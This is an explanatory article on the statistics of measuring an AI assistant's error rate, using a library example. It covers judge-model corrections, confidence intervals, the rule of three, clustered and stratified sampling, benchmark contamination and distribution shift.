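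Suppose the library runs a model judge on 10,000 further answers, and the judge passes 95.0% of them. The staff passed 294 of the 300 answers they marked, or 98.0%, while the judge passes 286 of the same 300, or 95.3%. The judge's pass rate is therefore 2.7 points too low. Adding this difference to 95.0% gives a corrected accuracy of 97.7% and an error rate of 2.3%.

In this case, using the judge makes the estimate less precise. If it caught five of the six wrong answers and rejected nine correct ones, it disagreed with the staff ten times, whereas the assistant was wrong only six times. The margin is then 2.1 points by the usual approximation, which is rough with so few errors, compared with 1.6 points using the staff's 300 marks alone.

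A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge only as much weight as it has earned:

accuracy = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unchecked answers − judge's average on the checked ones).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for the library is about 0.34, which gives an error rate of 2.1% with a margin of 1.3 points. According to a formula in Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the 10,000 judged answers are then worth about 114 extra human labels. The gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks, which is 0.28 here. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

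Arawjo also recommends choosing at least 30 answers at random for human marking, and not using those same answers to adjust the judge's instructions. The correction should be applied even if the judge and the humans agree closely. In one simulation, a judge with what researchers usually call almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If the judge agrees with every human mark, the method treats it as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction.

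### When the corrections fail

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ is more precise still. They tested the methods on sets of 414 to 494 comparisons in which people chose between two chatbots' replies, using the human labels for a tenth of each set. The 90% intervals for the share preferring one chatbot averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

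Rogan-Gladen works better than prediction-powered inference when the share of errors in the labelled answers differs from that in the population. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of answers wrong, and the library calibrates the strict judge on a collection in which half of the answers are wrong. The judge passes 53.5% of the collection, 3.5 points too many, and 95.3% of ordinary answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts 3.5 points from 95.3%, which gives an error rate of about 8%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate of 2%, provided that q0 and q1 are the same for the collection as for ordinary answers.

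A judge's accuracy on wrong answers (q0) and on right answers (q1) often differs between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a model judge to compare Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same q0 and q1 for both models estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (q0 + q1 − 1 was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated its lead at about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting q0 + q1 − 1 for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

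Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for small calibration sets. It estimates the model's error rate together with the judge's two error rates, but restricts the judge's rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. The method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers as one group.

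### Why rare errors are hard to measure

If the assistant gets 2% of answers wrong, the strict judge correctly flags 1.8% of all answers and mistakenly flags another 2.9%. Although it passes 97% of correct answers, about 62% of its flags are false alarms. This share grows as errors become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in 1,000 is a true case, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

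Correcting for the false alarms requires a very precise estimate of q1. If the library estimated the strict judge's q1 at 0.98 when it was really 0.97, the Rogan-Gladen error rate would be 3.1% instead of 2.0%. We can use a formula derived by Lee and colleagues to work out how good a judge must be before its corrected marks beat having people mark the same number of answers. At a 2% error rate, a judge with equal q0 and q1 would need both to be above about 98%, even with unlimited answers to judge.

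Estimating q0 is also difficult because a random sample contains few wrong answers, and the library's sample has only six. Rogan-Gladen gives an error rate of 2.4% if the judge catches five of them, as above, 3.0% if it catches four, and 2.0% if it catches all six. The formula gives a negative error rate whenever the judge's raw pass rate is higher than the estimated q1. Ravikumar's film sample had only three labelled titles that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative.

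The human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the estimates of q0 and q1 then measure how often the judge agrees with people, not how often it is right. We can correct for this if we know the human error rates and if the judge's mistakes are independent of the human ones. If the library's staff wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers, a true error rate of 2% would look like about 3%. They can remove most of these wrong rejections by rechecking the six answers they marked wrong, but to find errors they missed, they would have to recheck the other 294.

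## What a random sample of checked answers can bound

When the checked answers are a simple random sample, statistical methods can bound the error rate among the unchecked answers. In such a sample, every answer in the target population has the same chance of being picked. The library could number all the questions its readers asked last month and have a computer pick 300 of the numbers at random. A question asked a hundred times would appear in the log a hundred times, so the sample would reflect how often readers ask each question.

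The limits hold under four conditions. The answers must be drawn at random from the target population. They must be independent, so that one wrong answer doesn't make another in the sample more likely to be wrong. The model, its settings and its search tool must stay the same. And the staff must mark every answer correctly. Since the staff can't sample future questions, they also have to assume that these will be like last month's. Real checks often break at least one of these conditions, but suppose that the library's 300 answers meet them all.

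The size of the population hardly matters. A sample of 300 gives almost the same precision for three million answers as for 30,000.

### Intervals for six errors in 300

Another 300 answers would probably have contained a different number of errors. If the assistant's true error rate were 2%, about 16% of such samples would contain exactly six errors. About 6% would contain two or fewer, and 4% would contain eleven or more. A 95% confidence interval allows for this variation by giving a range, computed by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

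The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, includes every rate e that is close enough to the observed share p:

|p − e| ≤ 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a sample of n answers and the true rate. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. With p = 2% and n = 300, the condition holds for rates from about 0.9% to 4.3%. At 4.3%, for example, the standard error is 1.17 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 2.3 points, the distance between 4.3% and the observed 2%.

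The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its upper limit is the error rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain six errors or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain six or more. For the library, the interval runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

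The simpler formula taught in most introductory courses, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the library an interval of 0.4% to 3.6%, which is too optimistic. An assistant with a true error rate of 4% would make six or fewer errors in about 4% of samples, so a 95% interval that allows 2.5% on each side should include a rate of 4%. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed share, so a sample that happens to contain few errors produces an interval that is both too low and too narrow. If the sample contains no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. With a true rate of 0.5%, about 22% of samples of 300 would contain no errors, and the interval from each of those samples would exclude the true rate.

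Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) called the formula's coverage "chaotic" and the usual textbook advice on when it is safe misleading. One such rule allows the formula if a sample has at least five errors and five correct answers, which the library's sample has. The paper recommended Wilson's interval, or a similar Bayesian one, for small samples.

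Guidance for testers of language models has changed in a similar way. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) of the AI company Anthropic urged them to report the number of questions and a standard error with every score. The paper used the simple formula, which works well for thousands of questions and error rates that aren't close to zero. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued against using it on small tests. They simulated models with accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Wilson's interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For the library, the Bayesian interval is also about 0.9% to 4.3%.

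The interval also depends on which questions the rate is meant to describe. NIST notes that intervals are wider for all similar questions than for the benchmark's own, so two models can differ convincingly on the benchmark but not on the larger set.

Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. If the library checked 1,200 answers and found 24 wrong, the Wilson interval would still run from 1.3% to 3.0%. Automatic checking makes much larger samples practical. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used a program to check about 40,000 replies from each of five models for software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini named at least one in 2.15% of its replies, with a 95% interval of about 0.14 percentage points either way.

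### When every checked answer is right

Suppose instead that the staff check n answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, each answer is right with probability 1 − e, and all n are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 checked answers and no errors, the exact limit is 0.99%, and the rule gives 1%.

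Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized the rule in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the article's main example. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The upper limit for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. The absence of reactions so far therefore doesn't show that the new agent is safer. Drug regulators still use the rule for side effects that no trial participant has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods.

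Solving the same equation for n gives the number of answers a tester has to check. The last column of the table shows how many are needed if one of them turns out to be wrong.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Answers needed, no errors | Answers needed, one error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
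| Under 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

One vendor has advertised an error rate of "under 1 in 100,000". Supporting that claim would require 300,000 checks, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes an answer. The tester must also fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps drawing new samples of 299 until one has no errors will eventually get one, even from a much worse assistant.

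A sample with no errors is also hard to get. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would get all 299 answers right only 22% of the time. It would need a true rate of about one error in 1,300 answers to pass 80% of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the rate is above 1%.

When errors are rare, a sample of ordinary size that contains none provides very little evidence about their rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and the same arithmetic applies to wrong answers. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it tells the tester almost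 nothing about which of those two rates is true.

### Questions that go wrong together

Independence is easy to lose. A student working on one forgotten printer may ask the library's assistant five questions about him, and if the assistant has confused him with someone else, all five answers may be wrong. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster. With m questions in each cluster, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

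1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the library's 300 questions came from 60 readers who asked five each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the sample is worth about 167 independent questions. The Wilson interval widens to roughly 0.7% to 5.4%, and the upper limit after a clean sample of 300 would be about 1.8% instead of 1%.

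On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the clustering of questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the simple formula implied.

Clustering makes the ordinary interval even less reliable when there are only a few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with school mathematics problems written from templates, each of which yields many variants with different names and numbers. In samples of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score between draws was about 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary interval stayed about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling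 whole templates from the same 100 problems raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates give too little information about how templates differ. Widening the interval with an estimate of ρ from other questions restored coverage to at least 93%.

Tasks that share a source aren't always so alike. Programming tasks from the same software project had a median ρ of only about 0.03, and Qiu calculates that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

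Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Suppose the library asks each of its 300 questions ten times, and the model gets the same six wrong every time. Treating the 60 errors in 3,000 answers as independent would give an interval of 1.6% to 2.6%. But the staff have still tested only 300 questions, so the right interval is the original 0.9% to 4.3%.

Repetition helps only with the part of the variation that comes from the model's inconsistency. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

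[variance between questions + (average variance within a question)/K]/n,

where K is the number of answers to each question. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. After that, only new questions help.

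### Checking more where errors are likely

A tester who knows something about the questions in advance can use stratified sampling to estimate the error rate more precisely with the same number of checks. The tester divides the population into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the population.

Suppose obscure questions make up 10% of what the library's readers ask, and the staff expect error rates of about 1% on common questions and 10% on obscure ones. Under the statistician Jerzy Neyman's allocation, the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results, √(e(1 − e)). That product is about 0.9 × 0.105 for common questions and 0.1 × 0.3 for obscure ones, so out of 300 answers the staff would check 228 common ones and 72 obscure ones. If they found 3 and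 7 errors, the raw error rate would be 10/300, or 3.3%, but this gives obscure questions too much weight. Weighting each stratum by its share of readers' questions gives an estimate of 0.9 × 3/228 + 0.1 × 7/72, or 2.2%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples would equal the true rate for the population. If the staff's guesses about the two error rates are badly wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. If the guesses are right, about 237 checks give the same precision as 300 drawn at random, which is 21% fewer.

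Savings of this size also occur with real models. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller, cheaper model answer every question ten times, sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers to each disagreed, and allocated labels among the strata by a version of Neyman's rule. Across several benchmarks, this method needed on average 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

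A simpler version may capture much of the gain. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting by sorting the answers into strata by a model judge's score, sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, and taking the weighted average of the human marks. With ten strata, the best fixed correction based on the judge's scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests. Sampling strata out of proportion to their size sometimes helped more, but it made the estimate worse where the judge was confident and the human marks varied. When the team used an early batch of labels both to set the allocation and to compute the estimate, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

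Active sampling goes further and gives each answer its own chance of being checked. To keep the estimate unbiased, the testers weight each checked answer by one divided by that chance. Suppose a judge marks 200 of 10,000 answers as suspicious. The testers check half of these and one in 49 of the other 9,800, or 300 answers in total. If they find 40 errors among the suspicious answers and 2 among the rest, they estimate 40 × 2 + 2 × 49 = 178 errors, or 1.8%. One more error among the rest would raise the estimate by about half a percentage point, so a judge that overlooks many errors makes the estimate unstable. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that can also set these chances to minimize the estimation error for a fixed budget, given the costs of a human label and a judge's mark.

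Every answer must have some chance of being checked, and the tester must know that chance. If the staff checked only the 200 suspicious answers, they would find errors quickly, but no weighting would let them estimate how many errors were among the other 9,800.

### The average and the single answer

If the four conditions hold, the error rate of the library's assistant is probably between 0.9% and 4.3%, or roughly 90 to 430 wrong answers over the next 10,000 questions. The library could use this range to help decide whether to keep the service, but a reader can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is correct.

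Treating the upper limit on the error rate as the chance that a particular answer is wrong can mislead. Winkler and colleagues show the problem with an example from medical screening. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.023%, and using that figure gave her a 1.8% chance of having a disorder. The team's best estimate of the rate, which combined the record with expert opinion, was 1 in 14,000. That gave her a 5.3% chance, about three times the result from the supposedly cautious upper limit.

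The observed 2% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a reader's next question will get a wrong answer, when nothing is known about the question. If the question is about an obscure printer, the error rate on the 30 obscure questions is still a better estimate, but three of those answers were wrong, which gives a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 25.6%.

Even that figure is an average over obscure questions. Checking thousands more answers to other questions would give a very precise estimate of the average, but it would not show whether the assistant always gets the question about the printer wrong.

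## Why a checked sample does not bound errors on unchecked questions

The interval of 0.9% to 4.3% applies to the questions the library sampled from and does not limit the error rate on any others. A second assistant could give the same answers as the library's to every question readers asked last month and a wrong answer to every other question. Both assistants would get the same score on any sample from last month's log, even if the staff checked the whole log, so the staff could not tell from such a sample which of the two they have.

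Nobody expects a real assistant to behave like the second one. That expectation is reasonable, but it comes from general knowledge about language models, and the 300 marks provide no further evidence for it. Any estimate of the error rate on unchecked questions needs an assumption that links them to the checked ones, for example that the assistant will get obscure questions wrong as often next month as it did last month.

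Kaur lists three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in use from its safety test results. The sample must be large enough, its questions must represent the ones people will ask, and the model's success must extend beyond the questions in the test. A larger sample helps only with the first condition.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) recounts an early case from a NIST competition for programs that read handwriting. The training examples came from Census workers and the official test examples from high-school students. Programs that misread less than 1% of the Census workers' examples held back from training did substantially worse on the students' writing. Testing on more examples from Census workers would have made the estimate of that low error rate more precise without revealing the higher error rate on students' writing.

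### A different mix of subjects

The library's assistant got 3 of 270 common questions wrong (1.1%) and 3 of 30 obscure ones (10%). Suppose a local-history course begins, and half of readers' questions are now about obscure subjects. If we ignore sampling error and the rate within each group stays the same, the new error rate is

0.5 × 1.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.6%.

This is outside the earlier interval, although the assistant hasn't changed and the staff made no mistakes.

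The gap Calderon and colleagues found between recall of popular and obscure facts would have a similar effect. Without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-read fifth. Reasoning raised these figures to about 96% and 83%. At those rates, the model would fail to recall about 5% of the stored facts on a test with nine popular facts for every obscure one, and about 10% on an evenly split test.

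A change of subject can also increase abstentions instead of errors. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any of nine other categories. When it answered about people, reference texts supported 81.6% of its statements, close to the 84.4% for randomly selected subjects. But it also made claims about 22 of 100 nonexistent things, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43. The staff therefore can't assume that an assistant will abstain when it doesn't know something.

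The mix of questions shifts as habits change and new users arrive. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They scored the similarity of pairs of batches on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen batches scored 0.96 on average, batches from different user groups 0.61, batches from different periods 0.54, and batches from different places 0.05.

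They then trained small models on one batch and tested them on another. A model judge compared the answers with those of the same models trained on prompts like the test prompts. Models trained only on earlier prompts lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on prompts from other user groups or other places lost about 88% and won at most 2%. Prompts differed least between user groups, yet the models lost as often across user groups as across places, so the measured similarity of two batches is a poor predictor of how much worse the answers will be. These figures don't show how much an error rate would rise, because the judge may prefer an answer for reasons other than factual accuracy.

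### Questions that someone could check

A tester can mark an answer only if some reference settles the question. Subjects that people have written a lot about often have both good references and good coverage in training text. A checked sample can therefore over-represent the questions a model is most likely to get right.

This selection begins when testers write the questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) sorted factual questions into seven levels of obscurity and had GPT-5 write some of them. About 82% of GPT-5's questions fell into the two easiest levels, regardless of the difficulty requested in the prompt, so Li had to take most of the harder questions from databases.

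Quality filters then remove more questions. Li dropped questions about researchers with common names, because several people might fit the same answer. This makes marking reliable, but it also removes questions that people still ask and on which a model might confuse two researchers. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions failed their checks, which left about 2,200 of 5,000 candidates. Giordano and Razniewski drew Wikipedia titles at random, but kept a subject only if its article had at least 2,000 characters and the database Wikidata held at least ten statements about it.

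Suppose 20% of the library's new questions can't be checked against the encyclopedia, and the other 80% are half common and half obscure. The checkable questions contribute 0.8 × 5.6%, or 4.4 percentage points, to the overall error rate. The overall rate can therefore be anywhere from 4.4%, if every uncheckable answer is right, to 24.4%, if they are all wrong. In general, if a share u of the questions is uncheckable and the error rate on the rest is e, the overall rate lies between (1 − u)e and (1 − u)e + u, a range of width u.

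Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range, not a single value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but fewer people will accept them. The table shows this for the library.

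| Assumption about the uncheckable 20% | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% to 24.4% |
| Wrong at least as often as common questions | 4.7% to 24.4% |
| The same, and at most three times as often as obscure ones | 4.7% to 10.4% |
| Wrong exactly as often as obscure questions | 6.4% |

Manski's term "wishful extrapolation" means using untenable assumptions to draw conclusions beyond the data. The last row would be an example if the staff chose it only because they wanted a single number.

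Ranges for real models can be much wider. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They sampled 1,000 at random and found that Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567. A model judge checked the claims in those 567 articles against Wikipedia and found that it supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. If the judge made no mistakes, between 1.2% and about 32% of these claims were false.

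Adding the 433 subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover widens the range to 0.7–61%, with each article weighted equally. The team also searched a list of reliable websites and found usable evidence on 311 of the 433. That evidence narrows the range to 0.9–43%.

The share of claims left unsettled rose from 4% for articles one link away from Bush to 43% for articles six links away, while the share contradicted never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the references simply omit facts that the model states correctly. They may be right, but these figures don't establish it, because if the model invents a birthplace for someone whose Wikipedia article doesn't mention one, the judge will usually mark the claim as unsettled. The conclusion therefore assumes that unsettled claims are true about as often as settled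 ones. Calderon and colleagues found weaker recall of rare facts, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Tests that a model has already met

Benchmark developers usually publish their answer keys so that others can repeat the test. Giordano and Razniewski point out that model developers may then collect the keys along with other web text and train on them. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting score to that of a student who had the answer key during the exam.

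Models need to learn facts in training to answer questions, but a test underestimates a model's error rate on later questions if the model has seen the test questions more often than the later ones. Suppose a model has seen 400 of 1,000 test questions with their answers, and wrongly answers 1% of those and 10% of the others. Its measured error rate is 6.4%, but it will get 10% of new questions of the same kind wrong. This effect is hard to measure because a test with new questions may also be harder or easier than the old one. One way to avoid the problem is to use material that never appeared online, as Perrett and colleagues did when they tested a coding model on a statistics competition whose organizers had never released the entrants' programs.

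The library's sample may have a milder version of the problem. The model's developer probably trained it on encyclopedias, so it may do better on questions whose answers are in an encyclopedia than on the rest.

A test also becomes less informative once people use its results to correct the assistant. Suppose the staff give the assistant a note with the right answers to the six questions it got wrong, then ask the same 300 questions again and find no errors. The rule of three's limit of 1% doesn't apply to this result, because the staff changed the assistant in response to these questions. If the note helps with nothing else, the assistant still gets about 2% of other questions wrong.

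*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organizers ranked the entries on a public leaderboard and then on a hidden test. On the planning track, the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 on the planning track and −0.13 on the execution track, although the second figure comes from only 13 teams and could easily be due to chance. Scores may have dropped because teams fitted their entries to the public test, or because the hidden tasks were harder. The competition didn't test factual questions, so the 11.3-point drop can't be used to estimate how much reusing a question set inflates an assistant's score.

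### Changes in the model, the search tool and the wording

An assistant's error rate can change even if readers keep asking the same questions. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, the number of subjects for which it returned nothing fell from 90 to 15 out of 500, and the share of its statements that the reference texts supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The same change made little difference to the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the staff can't correct for a new setting by applying the same adjustment to every model.

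A provider can also alter the output without changing the model. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that two programs running identical model weights can give meaningfully different results, for example because one stores the numbers less precisely. Li cites a 2025 test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models produced different output from Meta's own version.

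The error rate also depends on how the model searches. In one of the studies that Patel and colleagues summarize, the same model scored 50–68% on ten maintenance tasks with a single search and about 90% when it could search in several steps. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but a gap that large suggests that the model should be checked again when its search method changes. Search engines also update their results constantly, usually without notice.

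Rewording a simple question seems to matter much less. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests on 13 models, comparing questions that stayed close to the source text with natural rewordings, and found no significant differences. This is some evidence that a result for one wording applies to other wordings of the same question. There is less evidence that it applies to reversed questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question was in its original direction and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning cut the difference to 2 points.

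### How far apart two error rates can be

If we know how the mix of questions has changed but not which questions the assistant gets wrong, the error rate can have changed by at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes. This distance is the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any set of questions.

Let p(c) be the share of question c in the old population and q(c) its share in the new one. The set with the largest difference contains every question that has become more common. Both populations' shares add up to 1, so whatever these questions have gained, the others have lost. The distance is therefore half the sum of all the changes:

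TV = ½ × Σ |q(c) − p(c)|.

The questions that the assistant gets wrong are also a set, and the probability of that set is the error rate. Since no set's probability can differ by more than the distance,

|new error rate − old error rate| ≤ TV.

The same reasoning applies to any subgroup. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) uses it to bound how much a group's share of the population can differ between two sources.

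At the library, obscure questions rose from 10% to 50% of traffic and common ones fell from 90% to 50%. The distance between the two mixes is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the error rate can change by at most 40 percentage points if the questions within each group stay the same. An assistant that got every obscure question wrong and every common one right would reach this limit, with its error rate rising from 10% to 50%.

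The staff know that their assistant gets 10% of obscure questions wrong and 1.1% of the others, so the overall error rate rises by 0.4 × (10% − 1.1%), or 3.6 points, from 2% to 5.6%. If they knew only the overall rate of 2%, the worst case would be that all the errors were on obscure questions. The assistant would then get 20% of those wrong, and the new overall rate would be 10%.

Completely new kinds of question are a greater risk. They could make up 40% of next month's traffic and replace only questions that the assistant used to get right. If the assistant got them all wrong, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 42%.

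The distance also depends on how finely we divide the questions. Two months might have the same shares of common and obscure questions even though no question appears in both months. The distance between the months is 0 if we compare those shares and 1 if we compare individual questions, and a distance of 1 puts no limit on how much the error rate can change. To get a useful limit, we have to group the questions and assume that the error rate within each group stays the same.

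We can apply the same inequality to two versions of a model that answer the same questions, by measuring the distance between the probabilities of their answers. If the distance is 3%, their error rates differ by at most 3 points, and we don't have to mark any answers to know this. Price and colleagues have developed methods for estimating this distance. But two versions can be far apart simply because they word the same facts differently, so a large distance doesn't show that the error rate has changed.

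### What reweighting repairs

The 5.6% figure comes from reweighting, which adjusts a sample to match a new mix of questions. Each checked answer gets a weight equal to its group's share of the new traffic divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for common questions and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for obscure ones. The six errors have a total weight of 3 × 0.56 + 3 × 5, or 16.7, which is 5.6% of the 300 checked answers.

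*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) develops a more elaborate version. Its formulas show that any such method requires every kind of question in the new traffic to occur in the population the tester sampled, and the model to be as accurate on each kind as it was before.

The encyclopedia's gaps violate the first condition. Uncheckable questions make up 20% of the traffic and none of the checked sample, so their weight would be 0.2/0, which is undefined. The staff could avoid this by counting questions about local football clubs, for example, as "obscure" and assigning them that group's 10% error rate, but this assumes that the assistant is as accurate about football clubs as about forgotten printers.

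The second condition can fail if the groups are too broad. Obscure questions might be mostly about printers one month and local companies the next, and the error rates for those topics might differ. Narrower groups make a constant error rate within each group more plausible, but more of them will have few or no checked answers.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The new estimate depends mainly on the 30 obscure questions, so it is only about as precise as an estimate from 70 answers drawn at random from the new traffic.

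Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the approach to cases where the mix has changed and people have checked only some outcomes. On hospital records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The method assumes that the choice of cases to check depended on features in the records. It can help if the staff checked too few answers about music, but not if they cannot check any. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) found that reweighting can also bring conformal methods, which aim to keep errors below a chosen rate, closer to their target after a shift to harder questions.

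### When past results predict new ones

This standard may seem too strict, since people routinely extrapolate from samples and are often right. An assistant that got 2% of last month's questions wrong will probably get about 2% of this month's wrong, and the library can't wait for certainty.

The evidence supports this objection over short periods. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated material, including news questions, medical questions and patents, and predicted each year's score from earlier ones. Predictions from the previous year's score alone had an average error about a third smaller than predictions from the average of all earlier years. Predictions from older scores were less accurate, and the largest errors grew the most. On a coding benchmark, predictions from 12-month-old scores had more than twice the error of predictions from the previous month's scores.

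Whether the error rate will rise or fall on later material is harder to predict. When Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models on material from successive years, the models did worse on later scientific citations and better on later news questions. A tester therefore can't add a fixed amount to an old error rate to allow for its age. Each experiment used only one kind of task, so the results don't show that a good score on news questions predicts a good score on medical ones.

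The error rate in a checked sample is most reliable as an estimate for new questions when the sample is recent, the same users are asking about the same subjects, and the product hasn't changed. It is much less reliable for a new group of users, a new search tool, or a subject with no checked answers.

The staff can test a linking assumption by checking predictions based on it. Patel and colleagues propose judging benchmarks this way, by how well their rankings predict rankings on other tasks. They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty: holding back a random part of the benchmark, holding back a whole category, and rewording the tasks.

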